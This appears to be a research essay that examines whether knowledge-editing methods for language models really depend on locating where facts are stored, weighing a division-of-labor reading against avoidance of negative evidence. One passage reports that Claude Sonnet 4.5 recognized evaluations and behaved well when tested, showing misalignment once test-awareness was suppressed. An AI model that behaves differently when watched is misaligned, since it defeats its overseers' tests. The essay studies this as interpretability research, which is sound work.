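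FiNE and *Mechanistic Unlearning* also recommend editing nearly opposite places. FiNE looks for neurons that contribute directly to the answer, and in GPT-J it finds most of them in higher layers than ROME and MEMIT edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* avoids such components because changing them may leave the fact intact in lower layers. When FiNE was limited to one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, its accuracy with other names for the subject was 73.7% at layer 5 and 87.3% at layer 20, so higher layers were better for this method and this test. Both papers attribute their gains to better localization, but they cannot both have found the one place where a model stores its facts.

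### Rules and circuits

Wang and colleagues report some of the largest gains. Their method, DMLE, edits mathematical and physical rules by spreading the changes over the layers that tracing suggested. Their strongest baseline puts the new rule in the prompt. On average over four models, DMLE beat this baseline by 13.9 percentage points on applying the rule to numbers and by 50.2 points on consistency across formulas, descriptions and numerical instances.

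The gains varied widely. In GPT-J, DMLE applied the new rule to numbers correctly in 59.2% of cases, compared with 30.9% for prompting. In LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 41.2% and 38.6%. DMLE also gave the new answer to the edited prompts in only 54.2% of cases in that model, compared with 95.2% for prompting.

The earlier comparison with default layers showed that most of DMLE's improvement in consistency over MEMIT did not depend on the traced layers. Wang and colleagues also did not test random layers or run a layer sweep, so nothing yet shows that DMLE needs the layers that tracing selected.

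*SCAN* (2026) locates components smaller than whole layers and reports better scores than its baselines on almost all measures after 1,000 sequential edits. It differs from the baselines in both the location and the method of editing, so the comparison cannot show how much the location contributed.

Knowledge of mechanism can also be about how edits work. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits to see which computations change when an edit succeeds. It finds that attention in the middle and late layers does most to promote the new answer, and it uses this result to guide changes to the model's activations. This approach does not require knowing where the model stored the old fact.

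### Edits that need a true claim about location

Location matters more when a model uses an edited fact as a step in its reasoning. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), a model answering a direct question retrieves the fact in shallow MLP layers at the subject. When the same fact is a hidden step in a longer question, the model retrieves it in deeper MLP layers at the last token. An edit to the shallow layers therefore changes the direct answer but not the reasoning for the longer question.

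The paper tested a prediction of this explanation and found that an existing editor did much better on questions where the edited fact was an explicit step than on questions where it was a hidden one. However, part of this result follows from how such edits work. For example, an edit might change the capital of Spain, and a question might ask for the capital of the country where Cervantes was born. The question never mentions Spain, so the key that the edit relies on may never occur at a subject token.

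*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model with a separate memory divided into experts, where different facts use different experts. For each fact, one expert carried 93% to 98% of the weight when the model read it. As a control, the paper also interfered with other experts, which left recall intact. It also checks whether the model reads the same expert when the fact is the second step of a two-step question. If the model read a different one, changing the first expert would correct the direct answer but leave the two-step answer wrong. Here the editing method depends on the localization claim being true.

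Deleting a fact should also depend more on its location than replacing it does, because a new answer written elsewhere can override the old one without removing it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in which they had chosen where the facts were stored. They continued training the models on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers. Training on the ordinary text could change every weight, but training on the details of each group of people could change only that group's own randomly selected 5% of the eligible weights.

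Existing methods for removing knowledge produced good outputs, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the knowledge. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, it erased the knowledge thoroughly and resisted those attacks. This is strong evidence that knowing where a fact is stored would help, if it is stored in a particular place. It also suggests a limit to Hase and colleagues' negative result for Fact Erasure. They measured erasure by the model's outputs, which could not distinguish an erased fact from a hidden one.

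The low precision of the existing methods is harder to interpret. The details to be removed occupied a random 15% of the eligible weights, scattered across nearly all layers. If a method changed every weight in a few whole layers, about 15% of the weights it changed would hold those details, whichever layers it chose. Models trained in the ordinary way do not confine details to a set of weights like this, and their facts may share weights, as Nishi and colleagues argue.

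## Division of labor or avoidance of negative evidence

Editing researchers still cite the localization claim as motivation, but they judge their methods by benchmark scores. This could be a healthy division of labor, in which some people build methods that work and others study what happens inside the model. It could also be a way to avoid negative evidence, because editing researchers can keep relying on the claim without having to address the test it failed.

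Nobody seems to have published either argument in full, but researchers have argued for some parts. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, and several researchers have publicly debated whether usefulness is the right standard for research on model internals. The remaining premises are reconstructions of what a defender or critic of the practice could say.

### The case for a division of labor

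The reconstructed argument has three premises:

1. The worth of a method does not depend on why its authors tried it.
2. Editing papers make no claims about model internals beyond the motivation in their introductions.
3. Other researchers study the localization question and correct mistakes about it.

If all three are true, an outdated sentence in an introduction does little harm.

The premise about the worth of a method relies on a distinction that the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is the grounds for accepting it. Fang and colleagues arrived at AlphaEdit's projection by thinking of MLP layers as memories, but the method's scores after 2,000 edits would be the same if they had found the formula by accident.

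*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explains why the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It gives an example from outside knowledge editing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. They had obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what was happening inside the model. The DeepMind team concludes that useful work does not require deep understanding.

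However, the team also says that in such work it is hard to verify that the behavior changed because the awareness was removed and not as a side effect of the intervention. If the vector had made the model behave worse in general, the 8% would not be evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 acts outside tests. The value of that result therefore depends on an interpretation of what the intervention did. The value of correcting a fact depends less on such an interpretation. If a model gives the right location for the Space Needle in every situation that matters and nothing else changes, its user has little reason to care how the edit works.

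The reason for choosing particular layers still matters when someone applies the method to a new model, because they have to choose layers before they have any scores. The old settings should carry over if early-to-middle MLP layers store facts in every transformer. But if those layers were only convenient places to write in GPT-J, the editor has no reason to expect this and has to test the layers again.

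Under Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification, an idea that only suggests a method needs no defense, but it cannot then serve as evidence. Meng and colleagues did more than use causal tracing to suggest a method, since they also used edits to test what tracing had suggested. Anyone who cites their paper as having shown where models store facts is treating it as evidence, so the quality of that evidence matters.

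### Do editing papers make claims about internals?

Some make almost none. Ripa and Davies edited a toolkit's default layer and drew no conclusion about where a model keeps its moral judgments.

Others clearly do, and Fang and colleagues make such claims in both the introduction and an appendix. *Moir*'s appendix on choosing layers presents tracing as "justifying the per-model choice" of where to edit, and describes the apparent concentration of facts in Qwen3 as "favorable for precise editing". This infers the quality of an edit from a trace. Hase and colleagues had tested that inference on individual facts three years earlier and found no support for it.

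In the same appendix, *Moir* says that the weights in the traced layers "do not store facts in isolation", and uses this to justify a constraint on the edits. *Moir* therefore supports two design decisions with claims about the model's internals, one that facts are concentrated and the other that they are mixed together. These claims are compatible, because facts could all lie within a few layers and still overlap there.

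A defender can make the weaker claim that the results do not depend on these claims about storage. One way to check is to delete every sentence about where the model stores knowledge and see what remains. AlphaEdit still outperforms MEMIT, and *Moir*'s comparison of two ways to estimate what an edit should preserve still stands. Wang and colleagues' method for editing rules keeps its scores, but there is no longer a reason to write formulas into one group of layers and numerical instances into another. X-Edit still corrects diagnoses, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues lose their grounds for calling it explainable.

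The weaker premise is therefore mostly true. Editing scores rarely depend on the localization claim, so a reader can accept the scores and ignore the claim. This is a good defense of the results, but not of the accompanying statements about where facts are stored.

### Does anyone correct the claim?

Some of the researchers who proposed the localization claim also helped others test it, as one would hope in a division of labor. Hase and colleagues thank Kevin Meng and David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME paper, for discussing the methods and conclusions of their study. Wang and Veitch later tested more generally whether locations can be inferred from edits.

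Corrections have also come from people who work on editing. Park and Jo write that localization gives evidence about where a model recalls facts but does not by itself determine the best layers to edit, so they measure editing performance directly. Benz and colleagues point out that ROME has to edit one specific layer, so if rewording a fact changes which layer the trace identifies, it is unclear which layer to edit.

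However, confirming a location by editing it is widespread. Hase and colleagues list 14 earlier works that checked a proposed location or direction this way. Two years later, Wang and Veitch listed 17 works that fit the same template, several of them from 2024. The lists give examples and overlap, so they do not show whether the practice is becoming more or less common.

A position paper shows how even specialists can still make the old inference. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field should judge research on model internals by the decisions it makes possible. Mor Geva, one of its 12 authors, also co-wrote the paper that first described MLP layers as key-value memories. One of the standards the position paper proposes is "mechanistic faithfulness", which an explanation meets if intervening on the components it identifies changes the target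 computation as predicted and leaves unrelated behavior intact.

ROME's argument for localization has the same form. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, optimized edits to random attention heads made answers more truthful while keeping them informative, so those edits could largely meet this standard too. An explanation that placed truthfulness in any of those heads would then count as faithful. Orgad and colleagues cite neither Wang and Veitch nor the 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues.

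Orgad and colleagues do propose another standard, specificity, that would reveal the problem. It requires the proposed component to explain the behavior better than alternatives do. For an edit, this means comparing the chosen location with others, the control Wang and Veitch ran. But Orgad and colleagues list editing methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit as examples of well-validated work without discussing whether these methods pass this test.

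So the third premise is only partly true. Researchers do correct the claim, but the corrections don't reliably reach the people who use it, and a division of labor works only if they do. An engineer can use published values for the strength of steel without measuring it, but has to find out when someone corrects them.

### Should usefulness be the standard?

Researchers have recently debated whether usefulness is the right standard for research on model internals. Neither side's arguments support the conclusion that, by this standard, ROME's editing scores vindicate the localization claim.

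Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people make because of an insight and "that would not have been taken otherwise". Applying this definition to causal tracing means asking which layer an editor would have chosen without the trace. Orgad and colleagues do not work through this case, but Datta and colleagues' comparison with random layers allows a rough answer. On zsRE, tracing helped in GPT-2 XL and made almost no difference in LLaMA2. An editor who could run a layer sweep would have little use for the trace in either model.

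The view of MLP layers as key-value memories does better by this definition. Without that view, Fang and colleagues might never have thought of protecting a matrix's responses to a set of keys. Orgad and colleagues credit it for the editing methods they list and do not mention causal tracing, so their classification could be right about the memory view without showing anything about where facts are stored.

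They also make the stronger claim that successful applications provide evidence that an insight reflects genuine model behavior and is not an artifact of the analysis. This is often reasonable, but it requires that the application would have gone worse if the insight had been false. The sweeps and random controls have not shown this for ROME.

Other parts of their proposal would make papers on editing more careful. They criticize comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which these simpler methods often steered a model's behavior better than interpretability methods did. Results in knowledge editing have been similar when fine-tuning baselines were properly trained.

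Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. These can be engineering benchmarks, but when the goal is understanding, a proxy task can also be a falsifiable prediction that follows from the hypothesis. The experiment by Hase and colleagues is a good proxy task by this standard, and its results counted against the localization claim.

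The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The team reports that this prediction was mostly false, and that results on tasks such as removing knowledge from a model were similarly poor. It then gave the research a lower priority, but still recommended sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected things inside a model. This is roughly the response a division of labor requires, because the failed test changed what the researchers did, even though they didn't discard the tool.

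Several people reject usefulness as the main standard. David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME paper, replied to the DeepMind post in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) after a NeurIPS workshop asked for his opinion. He compares the field's current transformation to that of Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century. As Orgad and colleagues summarize his argument, curiosity-driven research is worthwhile because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar point, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world.

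This defense justifies asking where models store facts, because the question can be worth asking even if the answer never helps anyone edit a model. But it doesn't support any particular answer. If the value of localization research does not depend on editing, its conclusions need evidence from elsewhere, such as tracing or experiments that disable weights. Bau had joined in using edits as evidence in 2022, and the argument from curiosity doesn't settle whether he can continue to do so.

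A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to the DeepMind proposal on different grounds. It describes the proposal as a hybrid that keeps the tools of interpretability but judges success by a chosen downstream metric, and it calls the view "quietly broken". The post is not about editing, but its description also fits much locate-then-edit research, in which researchers trace a model's internals and then publish an editing score. Once the score is high, they have little reason to check whether the trace was right.

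### The case for avoidance

The argument that researchers avoided negative evidence also has three premises: the negative result was public and prominent, researchers kept citing the claim as settled, and this practice counts successful edits as support for the claim but treats failed predictions as irrelevant. No published author seems to make this accusation in full. Hase and colleagues supply part of the third premise, but they do not accuse anyone of avoiding evidence.

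The result was prominent. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted the paper in 2023 as a spotlight poster. The finding was also easy to see, because the title contrasts localization with editing and the abstract states that causal tracing provides no insight into which MLP layer is best to edit, and that this raises questions about how earlier work chose its layers.

The paper's prominence shows only that a researcher could easily have found the result. Fang and colleagues cite the paper, so we know somewhat more about them, but even they may have known it only as another study that edits MLP layers.

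Whether authors cite the claim as settled despite the evidence depends on which version of it they cite. An editing researcher who says only that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact is not ignoring Hase and colleagues, who accept that statement. They call tracing "a reasonable localization method" and believe that it reveals where MLP representations contain factual information. They also describe their own result as changing facts from places other than where the facts are stored, "as measured by Causal Tracing".

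Hase and colleagues do not refute the separate claim that the weights in the traced layers store the fact, but they remove much of the support that successful edits seemed to give it. They most directly contradict the practice of using a fact's trace to choose where to edit that fact. X-Edit imitates this practice for images, and *Moir* follows it only with averages. The critic's premise is therefore true of some papers, but a sentence about tracing and recall is not enough to show it.

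Steven Greenberg's *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009) gives more precise terms for this. He examined the literature behind a claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease injures muscle in another illness. He found that authors tended not to cite papers whose data weakened the claim, a pattern he called citation bias. He also described how a hypothesis can come to be accepted as fact merely because later papers cite it as one.

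The localization claim may have changed in a similar way between the ROME paper's cautious introduction and later papers that refer to pinpointing stored knowledge. But Greenberg mapped a whole citation network, and a few selected papers cannot show that editing researchers as a group are biased.

Some editing papers also report the problem. *COMPKE* (2025), a benchmark that tests edited models on complex questions, notes in an appendix that causal tracing does not always reliably find the best location for editing. A correlation near zero would justify a stronger statement, because "not always" suggests that tracing usually works. Still, *COMPKE* mentions the problem, unlike the AlphaEdit paper.

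### Counting success but not failure

The premise about unequal treatment can be made exact with probabilities. Let $L$ be the localization claim and $S$ the result that edits work best at the traced place. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(L \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(S \mid L)\,P(L) + P(S \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

The result $S$ makes the claim more probable only if $P(S \mid L)$ is larger than $P(S \mid \text{not } L)$. But then the opposite result is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, since

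$$1 - P(S \mid L) < 1 - P(S \mid \text{not } L)$$

If success would make the claim more probable, failure must therefore make it less probable. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and $S$ has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Success then raises the probability of the claim to 0.6, and failure lowers it to 0.2. If $S$ has a probability of 0.9 in either case, the probability of the claim stays at 0.5 after success or failure.

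Hase and colleagues accept this symmetry, since their "different questions" reply also gives up editing as support for localization.

However, the rule applies to one test at a time, and the layer sweep in the ROME paper compared averages, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. A defender could therefore consistently hold that the localization claim predicts only the averages, so that the sweep is relevant and the fact-by-fact correlation is not. That position is more convincing if the defender states it before seeing the correlation. Meng and colleagues did conjecture in advance that any middle layer could hold any fact, which leads to a position close to this one.

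The evidence also doesn't show any one person applying a double standard. Meng and colleagues counted their edits as support in 2022, before the negative result existed, and later authors mostly repeat their conclusion without discussing either test. The imbalance arises between papers, as the favorable interpretation of the edits keeps circulating without the unfavorable test, and this can happen even if every author is honest.

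Protecting a claim from a failed test can be reasonable. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos argued that scientists normally keep a core idea and change the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. He considered this productive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and a bad sign if they only explain away failures.

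The core idea of locate-then-edit research would be that a fact has a particular place in a model and that knowing the place helps to change the fact. *Precise Localization of Memories* kept this idea after the negative result, replaced tracing with its own neuron scores, and showed that the scores could beat a random choice. Lakatos would probably have called this progress, at least in choosing where to edit.

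The reply that tracing and editing answer different questions is useful when it leads to a test. Hase and colleagues designed editing problems closer to tracing and checked whether the connection between tracing and editing results returned. It returned only slightly, in Fact Forcing. If the reply were used as a general excuse, it would be uninformative because it would fit any result.

### Ignorance, habit, page limits and inherited code

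An author could cite the same papers without wanting to avoid negative evidence. *Moir*, Wang and colleagues' paper on rules, and X-Edit do not cite Hase and colleagues, perhaps because their authors did not know the result. Ignorance explains less about Fang and colleagues, who do cite Hase and colleagues, although a person can cite a paper after reading little of it.

Habit could explain much of the rest. The usual name for this family of methods, "locate-then-edit", suggests that the first step finds something the second step needs. Papers also commonly cite research on model internals for its ideas. Orgad and colleagues report a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that such research has mostly conceptual influence, since most citations do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Editing papers may cite the localization claim in the same way that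 machine learning papers generally cite interpretability research.

Publication incentives strengthen the habit. Orgad and colleagues observe that new machine learning methods must show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability research does not face this pressure. An editing paper falls between the two fields. Reviewers will ask whether its method outperforms AlphaEdit, but they may never ask whether editing the traced layers works better than editing random ones.

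Page limits are a weaker explanation. A warning that tracing may not identify the best layer takes one clause, even if an introduction has no room to discuss causal mediation. Conference papers also usually have plenty of space in their appendices, where *Moir* and the AlphaEdit paper discuss tracing at greater length and *COMPKE* mentions the problem.

Inherited code may matter more than any of these. A toolkit such as EasyEdit comes with layer numbers for common models, and a researcher who runs it edits those layers without tracing anything. The researcher can later cite the ROME or MEMIT paper to justify the choice. The citation correctly explains how the layers were first chosen, from averaged traces, but not why this researcher used them. One could test this by comparing the layer numbers in released code with those in older repositories. If they match across many papers, copying is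 a better explanation than a shared belief about where facts are stored.

These explanations call for different remedies. Someone who did not know the result needs only to hear about it, and a comment in the toolkit's configuration file could reach people who copy its settings. Neither remedy would stop deliberate avoidance. A good test would be to see what authors do after a reviewer raises the negative result. The published papers do not contain this evidence, but it may exist because some conferences publish their reviews along with the revised papers.

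### Signs that separate the two readings

Since papers do not reveal their authors' motives, it is more useful to look at what researchers do with the evidence.

| What to look at | Expected in a division of labor | Expected if researchers avoid the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A control shows that the locating step adds nothing | Authors drop the step or keep it only to save time | Authors keep it as the stated reason for the method |
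| Citations of the negative result | Authors report what it found | Authors omit it or cite it for something else |
| Editing results that bear on location | Success and failure both count, or neither does | Success counts as support and failure as irrelevant |
| Claims of transparency or safety | Authors support them with separate tests | Authors base them on the location |

The first sign requires someone to run the control. Park and Jo compared traces with a sweep and then followed the sweep's result. Datta and colleagues compared tracing with random layers and with their gradient score, which they proposed as a replacement for tracing. Both fit a division of labor. The DeepMind team similarly recommends that interpretability work in general begin with the simplest method and add complexity only after simple baselines have failed. For an editor, this would mean trying the default layer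 or a small sweep before running any traces.

The clearest case of avoidance would be a paper that presents tracing as the reason its method works even though its own control shows that tracing adds nothing. None of the editing papers described so far does this. More commonly, papers leave the control out, as *Moir* and X-Edit do, which is compatible with both division of labor and avoidance.

Citations give mixed evidence too. Benz and colleagues correctly report Hase and colleagues' finding that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the traced one. But in the heading of that part of their paper, they call causal tracing a poor predictor of "knowledge localization", a different claim that depends on their own small experiment with reworded prompts. Critics of tracing can also distort the negative result by citing it as proof that tracing fails to find where facts are. The result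 shows only that, for short factual prompts in two models, tracing did not predict which MLP layer was best to edit.

Park and Jo also treat success and failure alike. Tracing and editing matched closely across layers in one of their diffusion models but not in the other. They concluded that the relationship depends on the model, rather than presenting the first result as confirmation and the second as a technical problem. Their evidence for where recall happens does not depend on the editing results, because it comes from three localization methods that agree with one another.

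Other authors could make it easier to check how they treat evidence by stating before an experiment which result would count against the localization claim. Similarly, Hase and colleagues recommend that researchers formalize their questions before using edits to validate a location or using a location to motivate an edit.

Claims of transparency or safety are the most important sign, because a mistake about location in these claims can mislead people who never read the editing literature. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recommend X-Edit for clinical use partly because it shows which layers caused an error. Orgad and colleagues say that an explanation for such settings should be reliable, meaning it should not vary much with random seeds or small changes to the input. Traces may not meet this standard, because the traced layer shifted when Benz and colleagues reworded a prompt. X-Edit's traces may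 be steadier because it traces images rather than sentences, but a hospital would need to see that tested.

The same applies to removing dangerous or private information from a model. A developer might tell an auditor that an edit deleted the information from the layers that stored it. If the localization claim is false for that model, the information may still be there, and tests of the model's answers may not reveal it, as Boglioni and colleagues found with existing removal methods. An auditor would therefore need to see attempts to recover the information, whatever the trace showed.
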